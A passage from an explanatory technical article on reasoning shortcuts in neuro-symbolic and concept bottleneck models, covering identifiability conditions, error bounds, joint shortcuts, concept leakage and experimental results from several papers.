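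Probabilistic models meet this condition. In digit addition, for example, the pair (0, 1) sums to 1 and the pair (0, 2) sums to 2. If the extractor gives each pair a probability of 0.5, each sum also gets 0.5, whereas certainty about either pair would give its sum a probability of 1.

The theorem needs four conditions:

- each image has one true concept combination
- each combination has one label
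- the model satisfies extremality
- the number of deterministic shortcuts is zero

Under these conditions, every model that reaches maximum likelihood has the correct concepts. The proof covers two ways an extractor could depart from them. It might identify the correct concepts in some images of a scene but assign probability 1 to a wrong combination in others. Because there are no deterministic shortcuts, those wrong combinations lead to wrong labels. Or it might split its probability between combinations for a single image, in which case extremality keeps the probability of the correct label below 1. Both reduce the likelihood. Bortolotti and colleagues write out the proof for mixtures of two remappings. For probabilistic models, the argument from confusion sets covers mixtures of any number of remappings.

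Without extremality, the labels may not determine the extractor's concept probabilities, even if every combination of concepts has its own label. Suppose a model picks the extractor's most probable combination and gives the corresponding label a probability of 1. An extractor could then assign 60% to the correct combination and 40% to a wrong one and still reach maximum likelihood.

The theorem also fails if labels are noisy. In the traffic-light task, each color has a different label distribution, so reading amber as simply red or simply green would fit the labels badly. The task therefore has no deterministic shortcuts, but reading amber as half red and half green is still a shortcut.

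If the extractor can learn any function, the count is zero only when every combination occurs in the data and has its own label. If a combination never occurred, α could map it to anything. The theorem is more useful for extractors that cannot learn every function, since their count can be zero even if several combinations share a label.

### How wrong the concepts can be

The number of shortcuts doesn't show how large the errors can be. Yang and colleagues (2024), whose analysis Marconato and colleagues summarize in their overview, compare two measures of error. Label risk is the average log loss on the labels, and concept risk is the average log loss on the concept combinations.

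Yang and colleagues relate these risks to what they call knowledge complexity, the average number of combinations that an observed label rules out. In the driving task with three concepts, "go" rules out seven of the eight combinations and "stop" rules out one. If half the images are labeled "go" and half "stop", the knowledge complexity is 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 1 = 4. The maximum is 7, because every observed label must leave at least one combination possible.

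Whenever the knowledge complexity is below its maximum, some extractors have zero label risk and arbitrarily high concept risk. The complexity reaches its maximum only if each observed label is compatible with exactly one combination of concepts. When labels are deterministic, this is also the condition for the label map to be injective.

Suppose an image shows only a pedestrian, and an extractor gives the true combination a small probability ε and assigns the rest to "red light only". The probability of "stop" is still 1, so the label loss is 0. The concept loss on that image is −ln ε, which grows without limit as ε approaches 0. It is 4.6 for ε = 0.01 and 13.8 for ε = 0.000001.

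The concept risk is unbounded because logarithmic loss puts no upper limit on the penalty for a confident mistake. If researchers counted the share of misread images instead, the error could not exceed 100%. In XOR, the extractor that inverts both bits reaches that limit. In the driving task, a model that fits the labels perfectly can misread only the images labeled "stop". The overview also describes a result by He and Li (2025) that, as the amount of data grows, the concept error depends on how much the solutions that fit the task's labels disagree with one another.

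## Can the right concepts be recovered even when the label map is not injective?

The right concepts can still be recovered if there are limits on what the extractor can learn. The previous section counted shortcuts for an extractor that sees the whole input at once and can turn any concept combination into any other. A more limited extractor may be able to learn only the correct solution, even if many combinations share a label.

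### Reading one digit at a time

In digit addition, 4 + 5 and 3 + 6 both give 9, as do eight other ordered pairs of digits. An extractor that processes both images together can swap the digits, outputting (5, 4) for (4, 5), or output (3, 6) for every pair that adds up to 9, and the sum will still be right.

Suppose instead that the model applies the same network to each image separately. The network doesn't know which digit is in the other image, so it has to read a 4 the same way whether the other digit is a 5 or a 0. Let a(i) be its reading of digit i. The model gets every sum right exactly when

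a(i) + a(j) = i + j for every pair that occurs

If all pairs occur, the pairs of equal digits (j = i) give 2a(i) = 2i, so a(i) = i. The correct reading is therefore the only solution, whereas about 4.7 × 10⁷⁸ remappings fit the labels when the extractor takes both images as input.

The result also holds if the network can classify two images of the same digit differently. If it classifies three images of a 4 as u, v and w, then u + v, u + w and v + w must all equal 8, because any two of the images can appear together. This is possible only if u, v and w are all 4. The network also can't divide its probability between several digits, because the model treats the classifications of the two images in a pair as independent, so uncertainty about one digit would make the sum uncertain.

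Using a separate network for each position gives slightly more freedom. The first network could read every digit c too high and the second could read every digit c too low, which leaves the sum unchanged. If all pairs of the digits 0 to 9 occur, c must be 0, because no reading can be above 9 or below 0. But if the first image never shows a 9 and the second never shows a 0, the first network can read every digit one too high and the second one too low. A single shared network could not do this, because pairs such as 4 + 4 still occur and it would read both 4s the same way.

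Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023) describe a more extreme case in *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision*. If the first image always shows a 1 and the second always shows a 7, two separate networks can classify them as 7 and 1 and still produce the correct sum, 8. Their guarantees for models with several networks therefore rely on the assumption that no network is completely wrong.

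### Which pairs the data must contain

A shared network is not enough if the data contain too few pairs. In the earlier example with only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, the network could misread all four digits, taking the 4 for a 3 and the 5 for a 6. There are ten ways to write 9 as an ordered sum of two digits and six ways to write 5, so 60 readings fit the two examples and 59 are wrong.

Simple algebra shows which pairs are enough. Let e(i) = a(i) − i be the error in reading digit i. If i and j appear together, their errors must cancel for the sum to be correct, so e(j) = −e(i). In the wrong reading above, the 4 is one too low and the 5 is one too high. If we link digits that appear together, the error changes sign at each step along a path of links. When a path returns to its starting digit after an odd number of steps, the error there equals its own negative, so it must be 0.

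A pair of equal digits is a path with one step. The pairs 1 + 2, 2 + 3 and 3 + 1 form a path with three steps, so they determine all three digits even though no sum pairs a digit with itself.

Ten of the 100 ordered pairs are therefore enough, namely 0 + 0, 0 + 1 and so on up to 0 + 9. The first determines how the network reads 0, and each of the others then determines one more digit. A network that fits these ten sums would also read 7 + 8 correctly, whereas an extractor that sees both images could output anything for a pair missing from the training data.

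In MNIST-Half, a benchmark with the digits 0 to 4, the links are too sparse to determine every digit. Its training sums are 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. The first two determine 0 and 1, but no odd path connects the other three digits. The network can therefore read 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3, or it can read 2 as 4, 3 as 1 and 4 as 2. Any other wrong reading that fits these sums would need a digit outside the range. Both wrong readings give two digits the same value, so requiring each digit to have its own value rules out both.

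### Why sharing the network doesn't solve XOR

A network that reads one bit at a time can learn only four functions, if it reads all images of the same bit alike.

| Reading of 0 | Reading of 1 | Label when the bits are equal | Label when they differ | Fits XOR? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no |

Marconato and colleagues show in their overview that this leaves only one shortcut, inverting both bits, compared with 15 for an unrestricted extractor. The table covers every pair of bits, so more data of the same kind would not remove this shortcut.

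When both images show the same digit, their sum determines that digit but their XOR doesn't. Two 4s add up to 8 and two 5s add up to 10, whereas two 0s and two 1s both have an XOR of 0.

### Inputs that repeat one concept

Wang and colleagues turn this observation into a general condition. Suppose an input consists of k images, and the same network reads one concept value from each. The label map is k-unambiguous if inputs that repeat a single value k times have different labels for different values:

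β(c, …, c) ≠ β(c′, …, c′) whenever c ≠ c′

Sums and products meet this condition, but XOR does not. The sum k × c and the product cᵏ each take a different value for every digit c, even though many pairs of digits share a product.

Wang and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for learning the concepts from labels, but they require learning to succeed for every distribution of images. The necessity proof uses the worst case, in which every image shows the same value. If every image in an XOR task showed a 0, a network that classified every image as a 1 would get every label right and every concept wrong.

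A task that fails the condition may still be solvable with better data. Suppose the label is the first digit minus the second. Two equal digits always give 0, so the label map is not 2-unambiguous. But if all pairs occur, a network that gets every label right must satisfy a(i) − a(j) = i − j, where a(i) is its reading of digit i. It must therefore shift every digit by the same amount, and 0 is the only shift that keeps all the readings between 0 and 9.

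The sufficiency proof assumes that the k images are independent draws from one distribution. Repeats are then certain to occur in the long run. For example, a digit that makes up 10% of the images fills both positions in 1% of the pairs. The dataset with only 4 + 5 and 3 + 2 breaks this assumption because 4 never appears with another 4, so a wrong reading can fit the data even though addition is k-unambiguous. Wang and colleagues leave dependent concepts to future work.

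The condition also extends to models with several kinds of concepts. In one example, one network reads two digits, another reads an operator (plus or times), and the label is the result. If every digit were a 2, the operators would be indistinguishable, because 2 + 2 = 2 × 2. With only the digits 3 to 9, the two operations give different results whenever the digits are equal, and the extended condition holds.

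### How label error limits concept error

Trained models rarely get every label right, so we need to know how many concepts a model can get wrong when it gets only a few labels wrong. The concept error is the share of single images that the network misclassifies, and the label error is the share of inputs with a wrong predicted label. For a k-unambiguous label map, Wang and colleagues prove that the concept error is at most a constant times the k-th root of the label error.

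The exponent comes from counting only one kind of mistake:

1. Let E(i, j) be the probability that an image shows i and the network reads it as j. These probabilities add up to the concept error.
2. Because the images are independent, the probability that all k of them show i and the network reads them all as j is E(i, j)ᵏ.
3. By k-unambiguity, each such case leads to a wrong label. The label error is therefore at least the sum of E(i, j)ᵏ over all i ≠ j.

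For example, suppose the label is the product of the digits in two images, and that 90% of images show a 0 and 10% show a 1. A network classifies every 0 correctly but classifies every 1 as a 2. If either image shows a 0, the predicted product is still 0, which is correct. The predicted label is wrong only when both images show a 1, which happens in 0.1² = 1% of pairs. The network misclassifies 10% of the images, which is the square root of its 1% label error rate.

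But the square root alone is not the guarantee. With n possible concept values, there are n(n − 1) ways to mistake one value for another, and the full bound is

concept error ≤ ((n(n − 1))ᵏ⁻¹ × label error)^(1/k)

For pairs of digits, n = 10 and k = 2. A label error of 1% therefore guarantees only that the concept error is at most √(90 × 0.01), or about 95%. To guarantee a concept error of at most 10%, the label error would have to be about 0.011%.

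Addition has a much better guarantee, because misreading only one of the two digits always changes the sum. If the network misreads a share r of the images, it misreads exactly one digit in a share 2r(1 − r) of the pairs, and all of those sums are wrong. With a label error of 1%, r is therefore either at most about 0.5% or at least about 99.5%. The previous bound of 95% rules out the second possibility, so the network misreads at most about 0.5% of the images. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that if the label map is k-unambiguous and changing the concept in one particular position always changes the label, the concept error is at most roughly proportional to the label error once the label error is small.

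The two cases also need different amounts of data. For pairs, halving the acceptable concept error roughly quadruples the number of training examples in the general bound, but only doubles it in the bound for tasks like addition. Wang and colleagues trained digit readers on weighted sums with known weights, and accuracy on single digits exceeded 98% even with ten digits per sum.

These bounds use label accuracy, and calibration cannot take its place, because a model that ignores the image can still be perfectly calibrated.

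### Concepts as the solution to a puzzle

k-unambiguity makes sense only if repeating a concept gives a valid input. He and Li (2025), in *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, object that this is often not the case. If the images spell out a calculation such as 3 + 5, for instance, a row of three plus signs has no result.

In their own analysis, they instead assume that the extractor gives two images the same concept value exactly when the images show the same thing. This assumption is more plausible because pretrained networks often place similar images close together. Learning then means sorting the images into groups and naming each group. Every training example limits the possible names. For instance, 4 + 5 = 9 requires the names of two particular groups to add up to 9. Finding names that satisfy every example is a constraint satisfaction problem.

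He and Li prove that a task is learnable under this assumption exactly when its puzzle has one solution. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the acceptable concept error. This growth is slow because there are only finitely many ways to name the groups. If each new example has at least a fixed chance of contradicting a given wrong naming, the probability that no example contradicts it shrinks exponentially as examples are added.

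When the puzzle has several solutions, He and Li show that the expected concept error with unlimited data is at most d/L, where d is the number of concept values on which the solutions disagree and L is the total number of values. Take the digits 0 to 3 and the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 3 and 1 + 2. The first two sums determine 0 and 3, but the network can still swap 1 and 2. The solutions disagree on two of the four digits, so the bound is 50%. A network that swaps 1 and 2 has exactly this error if all four digits are equally common. For XOR, the two solutions disagree on both values, so the bound is 100%, which the inverting network reaches.

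### A test based on swaps

Solving the whole puzzle can be hard, so a simpler test would be useful. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino study one that swaps two concept values at a time. They mostly consider mappings that use each value exactly once. A set of constraints passes the test if swapping two values in a valid mapping never produces another valid mapping.

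Passing this test is necessary for a unique solution, because a swap that turned the correct mapping into another valid one would give at least two solutions. One of their examples fails for this reason. It has four groups of images and the digits 0 to 3. The digits for the first and last groups must add up to 3, and so must the digits for the middle two. Swapping 1 and 2 in the correct mapping (0, 1, 2, 3) gives (0, 2, 1, 3), which is also valid. In total, eight mappings satisfy the constraints.

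But passing is not sufficient. Their counterexample has three groups, whose values must follow one another in a cycle in which 0 comes after 2:

- the second value is one step after the first
- the third value is one step after the second

The correct mapping is (0, 1, 2). Swapping 0 and 1 gives (1, 0, 2), which breaks the first rule because 2 comes after 1. Every other swap also breaks a rule, so the constraints pass the test. But (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) also satisfy the rules. The rules determine the order of the values but not where the cycle starts, and a single swap cannot move all three values one step along.

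Takemura and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a task has no shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Finding one alternative mapping proves that a shortcut exists, but proving that none exists may require ruling out every alternative. Their solver took less than a second on each of eight benchmarks, with the search capped at 10,000 mappings.

| Benchmark | Shortcuts if values may repeat | Shortcuts if each value is used once |
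|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 2 | 0 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 35 | 1 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 0 |
| BDD-OIA (driving) | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |

The two shortcuts for MNIST-Half are the two wrong readings derived above. The shortcut count for the driving task is based on only a few made-up examples, not the full dataset. It is therefore the number of shortcuts that those examples fail to rule out, and more examples could only lower it.

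### Which relabelings count as symmetries

Takemura and colleagues trace shortcuts to symmetries in the constraints. They define a symmetry as a relabeling of the concept values that keeps every valid mapping valid. Moving each value one step along the cycle is an example. If a symmetry connects two shortcuts, one can treat them as the same fault with the concept values relabeled.

In *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, Xu (2026) disputes that this definition fits the benchmarks on which Takemura and colleagues tested their methods. The definition applies one relabeling to every concept, so all the concepts must share one set of values. It also requires as many concepts as values. Four of the eight benchmarks don't meet these requirements. CLE4EVR, for example, shows two objects that each have a color, a shape, a material and a size, with two or three possible values for each attribute.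 Swapping "red" with "large" makes no sense. In BDD-OIA, 20 yes-or-no concepts determine the action, and a mapping cannot give each concept a different value when there are only two. This also casts doubt on the driving task's entry in the last column of the table above.

One could add dummy values until every attribute has the same number of values. Xu tried this on CLE4EVR and found that 90.91% of the pairs of solutions had no symmetry connecting them. The result also depended on the order in which a configuration file listed the attributes. Xu proposes giving each concept its own relabeling, and under this definition symmetries connect every pair. The task still has shortcuts, but all its solutions are relabelings of one another. The dispute does not affect the swap test or the cycle counterexample, in which all the groups share one set of values.

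For yes-or-no concepts, the only possible relabeling is to exchange yes and no. In XOR, doing this for both bits turns 00 into 11 and 01 into 10, so a symmetry connects the two combinations that produce each label. In the driving rule, three combinations lead to "stop", and exchanging yes and no for either concept, or for both, would turn one of them into "go". Xu's symmetries only relabel the values within each concept, so they explain the inverted bits but not why a pedestrian is treated as a red light, an error that exchanges two concepts.

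Xu also trained models on digit arithmetic and found 94 cases in which a model predicted the right label from the wrong digits. All of them had the label 0, the one value the theory had identified, because a factor of 0 makes the product 0 whatever the other digit is. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 played the role of 0, every such case occurred at the label that a 7 determines. Many of the original 94 cases were probably ordinary misreadings that left the product unchanged because the other digit was 0. If the models had misread digits independently at their measured error rates, Xu would have expected 6.2 cases per training run, compared with the 9.4 observed.

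## What changes when the model also learns the label map?

Until now the label map was fixed and correct, so only the extractor could go wrong. In a concept bottleneck model, training adjusts both. An injective rule then no longer guarantees correct concepts, because the extractor can scramble them and the label map can learn to undo the scrambling.

### Scrambled concepts with correct labels

When the talkative driving rule is fixed, its four labels determine the concepts. Suppose instead that the model learns the rule from data, and that its red-light concept is correct while its pedestrian concept switches on when the scene contains a pedestrian or a red light, but not both.

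| What is in the scene | Pedestrian concept | Red-light concept | Label from the learned map |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | no | no | go |
| pedestrian only | yes | no | stop for pedestrian |
| red light only | yes | yes | stop for light |
| both | no | yes | stop for both |

Every label is right. The learned map differs from the talkative rule in the last two rows, and this difference cancels the extractor's error.

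The same construction works for any one-to-one recoding r of the concept combinations. If the extractor outputs r(g) instead of the true combination g, and the label map sends each combination c to β(r⁻¹(c)), the result is β(r⁻¹(r(g))) = β(g). The label probabilities stay the same on every input, and so does any calibration score computed from them.

The fault appears when a person corrects a concept by hand, which bottleneck models allow and researchers call an intervention. At a red light with an empty crossing, this model wrongly reports a pedestrian. If a person corrects that to "no", the label changes from "stop for light", which is correct, to "stop for both", which is wrong.

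### Which recodings are harmless

If nobody annotates the concepts during training, people name them afterwards by comparing them with annotated examples. An extractor that only swaps the two concepts, or reverses "yes" and "no", therefore does no harm as long as the label map changes to match.

Bortolotti and colleagues therefore say that a model has the intended semantics if it meets two conditions:

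- each learned concept corresponds to one true concept, perhaps in a different order and with its values renamed
- the label map reverses the reordering and renaming, then applies the correct rule

A pair (α, β) has the intended semantics when α = ψ ∘ P and β = β* ∘ P⁻¹ ∘ ψ⁻¹, where β* is the correct label map, P reorders the concepts, and ψ renames the values of each concept separately. A joint reasoning shortcut is a pair that reaches maximum likelihood without having the intended semantics.

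The fault can lie in the concepts, the label map or both. For example, if no training image shows a pedestrian together with a red light, even a model with perfect concepts may learn the wrong label for that combination.

Two yes-or-no concepts have eight harmless recodings, because the concepts can be put in two orders and the values of each can be named in two ways. The scrambled extractor is not one of them, since its pedestrian concept depends on both true concepts.

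The XOR model that inverts both bits is a reasoning shortcut when the label map is fixed, but under this definition it counts as harmless when the map is learned, because it has only swapped the names 0 and 1. That is reasonable if people check what the concepts mean before naming them, but a user who assumed that "1" meant 1 would still misread every digit.

### Learning subtraction in place of addition

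Bortolotti and colleagues illustrate joint shortcuts with MNIST-SumParity, where a model must predict whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd. Even with the correct label map, an extractor can classify every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1, and the model will still predict every label correctly.

Now suppose that the training data never show an even digit followed by an odd one. A model that learns its own label map can read each digit's parity and then subtract:

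| First digit | Second digit | Learned calculation | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| even | even | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| odd | odd | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 |
| odd | even | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 |
| even | odd (not in training) | 0 − 1 = −1 | 1 |

The model fits the training data perfectly but fails on the digit pairs missing from it. As Marconato and colleagues point out, a model with the correct label map labels those pairs correctly even if it recognizes only whether each digit is odd or even, because 0 + 1 is still odd. Learning the label map therefore adds a failure that misreading the digits alone would not cause.

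### How many more solutions there are

Bortolotti and colleagues count joint shortcuts by taking all deterministic pairs (α, β) that give the correct label on every combination in the support, then subtracting those with the intended semantics. This extends the count for fixed label maps, which subtracts only the identity.

For the talkative rule, α must keep all four combinations distinct because they have four different labels. There are 4! = 24 ways to do this, and each allows only one label map. Eight of the 24 are harmless, so 16 joint shortcuts remain, compared with none when the rule is fixed.

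The ordinary driving rule has 208 joint shortcuts, compared with 26 when the label map is fixed. But many of the 208 differ only in parts of the label map that the model never uses. For instance, if the extractor outputs only "neither" and "red light only", the label map can return anything for the other two combinations. Counting each set of duplicates once leaves 100.

The table also includes counts by Bortolotti and colleagues for two reduced versions of the parity task, in which the model reads each digit separately. Most of these counts are estimates.

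| Task | Shortcuts, fixed map | Joint shortcuts | Joint shortcuts without duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkative driving rule | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Ordinary driving rule | 26 | 208 | 100 |
| Parity, few digits | 63 | about 111,000 | about 127 |
| Parity, more digits | about 262,000 | about 5.4 × 10²⁰ | about 4.2 million |

Duplicates account for most of the very large increase in shortcuts in the parity task. Without them, learning the label map roughly doubles the number of shortcuts in the smaller version of the task and multiplies it by 16 in the larger one.

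### When labels still determine the concepts

The identifiability theorem for a fixed label map also holds when the model learns the map, with joint shortcuts in place of ordinary ones. If a task has no deterministic joint shortcuts, every model that meets the theorem's other conditions and reaches maximum likelihood has the intended semantics. The guarantee is slightly weaker than in the fixed-map case because it allows harmless recodings.

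One of those conditions is extremality. A bottleneck model with a linear label map doesn't always satisfy it, but Bortolotti and colleagues prove that it does when the weights are large enough to make the model nearly certain of one label for each combination.

The count is never zero if there are at least two concepts and the extractor sees the whole input and can learn any function. Such an extractor can always mix concepts together, as in the scrambled driving model, however detailed the labels are.

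In digit addition, reading one digit at a time removes this freedom. If a(i) is again the network's reading of digit i, the learned label map must satisfy

β(a(i), a(j)) = i + j for every pair of digits

If the network assigned 4 and 6 the same symbol, the model would give 4 + 1 and 6 + 1 the same label, and one of them would be wrong. The network must therefore assign a different symbol to each of the ten digits. Which symbol stands for which digit can still vary, but this only renames the digits.

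Parity labels don't have this effect. Replacing a 4 with a 6 never changes whether the sum is odd, so the labels don't prevent the network from merging the two digits.

### What trained models learned

Bortolotti and colleagues trained several kinds of models on addition, parity and a version of Clevr, a dataset of computer-generated scenes with simple objects. The models processed each digit or object separately. The researchers matched the learned concept values to the true ones as well as possible before scoring them, so renaming alone didn't count as an error.

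The table shows average F1 scores over five training runs. F1 combines the share of a class's cases that a model finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct, and its maximum is 1. The researchers scored each label map by giving it the true concepts as input.

| Task | Model | Labels | Concepts | Label map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | concept bottleneck | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
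| Parity | concept bottleneck | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Parity | probabilistic logic, learned map | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| Parity | DeepProbLog, correct map | 0.99 | 0.43 | fixed |
| Clevr | concept bottleneck | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

The results agree with the theory. Addition has no joint shortcuts if the model reads digits separately, and the bottleneck model learned both the concepts and the label map almost perfectly. On parity, all the models learned poor concepts, though the concepts were better with the correct map.

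The concept score of 0.07 is the score expected from a model that reads only parity. Such a model uses two values, which the matching step might pair with 4 and 7. Every even digit then counts as a 4, so the model finds every 4, but only a fifth of the digits it labels 4 are correct, and its F1 for that digit is 1/3. The same is true of 7. The other eight digits score 0, so the average is 0.067.

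The researchers also trained a bottleneck model on the biased parity data. Its label F1 was 0.99 on the kinds of pairs it had seen and 0.01 on pairs with an even digit followed by an odd one. Training the label map on true concepts alone left the score on these even-odd pairs at 0.01, and annotating the concepts alone raised it to 0.40. Doing both raised it to 0.97.

### When a concept score contains too much information

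A concept can also be right about the thing it names and still contain information it shouldn't. Suppose that when there is a pedestrian, a model gives "pedestrian" a score of 0.90 if the light is green and 0.99 if it is red. Both scores are correct when rounded to yes or no. But the difference between them also encodes the color of the light, which the label map can use, while a person sees only that the model is confident there is a pedestrian.

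Researchers call this leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure it with mutual information I, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. For a learned concept ĉ, a true concept c and a label y with entropy H(y), their score is

leakage = max(0, (I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)) ÷ H(y))

The first score is 0 if the learned concept reveals no more about the label than the true concept does, and it can't exceed 1. A second score measures extra information about the other concepts.

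XOR shows how leakage differs from mis-grounding. If both bits are random, the first bit alone gives no information about the label. The table compares four ways a model could compute its first concept.

| What the first concept outputs | Accuracy after rounding | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| the true bit | 100% | 0 |
| the inverted bit | 0% | 0 |
| the true bit, with the label hidden in the decimals | 100% | 1 |
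| the label itself | 50% | 1 |

When its name is fixed in advance, the inverted bit is mis-grounded but doesn't leak. The third concept leaks but still tracks the true bit. The concept in the last row has both faults because it now tracks the label instead of its bit.

Ordinary measures of concept accuracy can miss leakage completely. On 3dshapes, a synthetic image dataset, Parisini and colleagues compared two models that both predicted every concept and every label correctly. When they replaced the predicted concept scores with the true values, one label map still matched the accuracy of a reference map trained on true concepts, but the other's accuracy was 67 percentage points lower. The second map had learned to rely on details of the predicted scores that the true yes-or-no values don't contain.

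The two models differed in how much weight training gave to the concept annotations. Developers who train both parts together often minimize

label loss + λ × concept loss

The better model used λ = 0.1 and the worse one used 0.01. Parisini and colleagues also found more leakage in eight of nine comparisons when they removed about a third of the concepts, and in seven of nine when the label map was too simple for the task. In both cases, a model can improve its predictions by storing the missing information in the concepts it has.

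### Swapping the extractors of independently trained models

If "red" means the same thing in two models, the label map of one should work with the extractor of the other. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez built a test on this idea in June 2026. They trained five models independently, then paired each extractor, which they call a concept detector, with the label maps of the other four, giving 20 swapped pairs.

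Their synthetic task used images of a single shape that varied in form, color, size and position. Ten yes-or-no concepts described these attributes, and the label was one of five classes based on form and color. The researchers varied only λ, with these average results for standard joint training:

| λ | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, swapped pairs | Agreement with true concepts | Label map given true concepts |
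|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% | 23.3% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 26.1% | 56.6% | 33.8% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 98.5% | 100% |

With weak concept supervision, the original models were almost perfect, but swapped pairs did about as well as guessing among five classes. Agreement with the concept annotations was 51.6%, lower than the 60% that an extractor would get by always outputting "no". That baseline is 60% because each image has one form, one color, one size and one position, so exactly four of the ten concepts are true.

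Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez describe this as leakage, but the concepts were still wrong after rounding, so they were also mis-grounded. The swapped accuracies varied widely, with a standard deviation of 24.5 points at the lowest λ. The researchers explain that each model learned its own permutation of the concepts, and a few pairs happened to match.

Under Bortolotti and colleagues' definition, a pure permutation would be harmless, but it would still mislead a user here because the annotations had given the concepts fixed names. Swapping alone can't distinguish a pure permutation from a scrambled code, and it can also miss errors that the models share. If two models with the correct parity rule both map even digits to 0 and odd digits to 1, swapping their extractors would not reduce accuracy.

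The results were very different on CUB, a dataset of bird photographs with 200 species and 112 annotated attributes. With λ = 1, accuracy was 70.7% for the original pairs and 70.2% after swapping. The extractors' outputs matched 95.7% of the annotations, and all 112 concepts met the researchers' threshold for reliability. When the researchers randomly reassigned the true concepts before passing them to the label map, accuracy fell to 0.5%, which is chance for 200 species. The map therefore depended on which attributes were present, not just on how many.

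Individual predictions could still rest on doubtful concepts. For a photograph of a groove-billed ani, the five extractors assigned "grey legs" probabilities of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99, and the model misclassified the bird as a shiny cowbird.

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez also trained one extractor with five label maps at once, hiding a random fifth of the concepts from each map. The extractor then gains less from a private code that suits only one map. On the synthetic task with λ = 0.1, this raised swapped accuracy from 26.1% to 48.6%. Adding a penalty for relying on unreliable concepts raised it to 50.5%. At λ = 0.01, the two methods reached only 27.1% and 29.5%, so they did little to replace the missing supervision.

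### Random concepts can be accurate too

Post-hoc concept bottleneck models start from an already trained network. They leave it unchanged, compute concept scores from its internal activations, and train a new label map on those scores. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (June 2026) tested what happens when the "concepts" are meaningless random combinations of activations.

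On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy approached that of the original network as the number of random concepts grew. Models with real concepts did only slightly better than models with the same number of random ones. The same pattern appeared on CUB and two other datasets.

A small invented example shows why. Suppose the network has two activations, a₁ and a₂, and the random concepts are

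- s₁ = 2a₁ + a₂
- s₂ = a₁ − a₂

If the original classifier used the quantity a₁ + 2a₂, the new label map can use s₁ − s₂, which is the same number. The label probabilities and their calibration are then identical. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that such exact recovery is possible if the original classifier is linear, the activations vary in only m independent directions, and there are at least m random concepts.

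High accuracy is therefore no evidence that post-hoc concepts mean anything, though it doesn't show that they are meaningless. To test whether they mean anything, the researchers used synthetic images of colored, textured shapes for which they knew the true concepts. They compared the learned label map with the correct one, using the same concept scores for both.

| How the concepts were trained | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy, learned map | Label accuracy, correct map |
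|---|---|---|---|
| on images from the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| same images, 25% of concept labels randomly wrong | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| on images that looked very different | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| with concept labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| with concept labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The learned map hid all these failures. In the last row, the correct map did barely better than guessing among the 36 classes. Random mistakes in the concept labels did little damage because they averaged out during training, but consistent mistakes changed what the concepts meant.

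Correct concept predictions didn't prevent leakage either. The model in the first row predicted every concept correctly, but its learned label map still used extra information in the concept scores.

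## How often do trained models end up with the wrong concepts?

A task can have thousands of shortcuts that models never learn in training, so how common shortcuts are in practice can only be measured by testing trained models. Marconato and colleagues ran the first systematic tests in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, the 2023 paper that also introduced the shortcut count.

### The 2023 experiments

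The researchers began with two tasks whose training data covered every combination of concepts. One was the XOR of three bits, which the model received directly rather than as images. The other was digit addition. For each of three methods, they trained models until 30 had almost fully fit the labels, with a likelihood of at least 0.95, and then counted how many had learned a shortcut.

| Method | XOR, joint reading | Addition, joint reading | Both tasks, separate reading |
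|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 100% | 96.7% | 0% |
| Semantic loss | 100% | 82.9% | 0% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Most successful models learned a shortcut when the extractor saw the whole input at once, but none did when it had to read each bit or digit separately. For XOR, the second result depends on the number of bits. If the same network reads each of three bits, inverting them all changes whether the number of ones is odd, so the labels rule out that shortcut. Inverting both bits of a two-bit input leaves the label unchanged, and the network learned this inversion in 11 of the 20 runs by van Krieken and colleagues.

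Reading each digit separately did not prevent wrong concepts when the training data left out many combinations. MNIST-EvenOdd is a version of digit addition with only 16 of the 100 digit pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. A model can read the even digits as odd ones and still get all of these sums right. The table shows the results on this task and on the full BDD-OIA dashcam dataset.

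| Task | Method | Label F1 | Concept F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | DeepProbLog | 0.85 | 0.001 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | Semantic loss | 0.99 | 0.002 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | Logic Tensor Networks | 0.98 | 0.003 |
| BDD-OIA | DeepProbLog | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| BDD-OIA | DeepProbLog, extractor trained on concept annotations | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Guessing digits at random would give a concept F1 of about 0.1. The models on MNIST-EvenOdd scored far lower, which shows that they had learned to match digits to the wrong concepts, rather than simply failing to tell the digits apart. This happened in practically every run.

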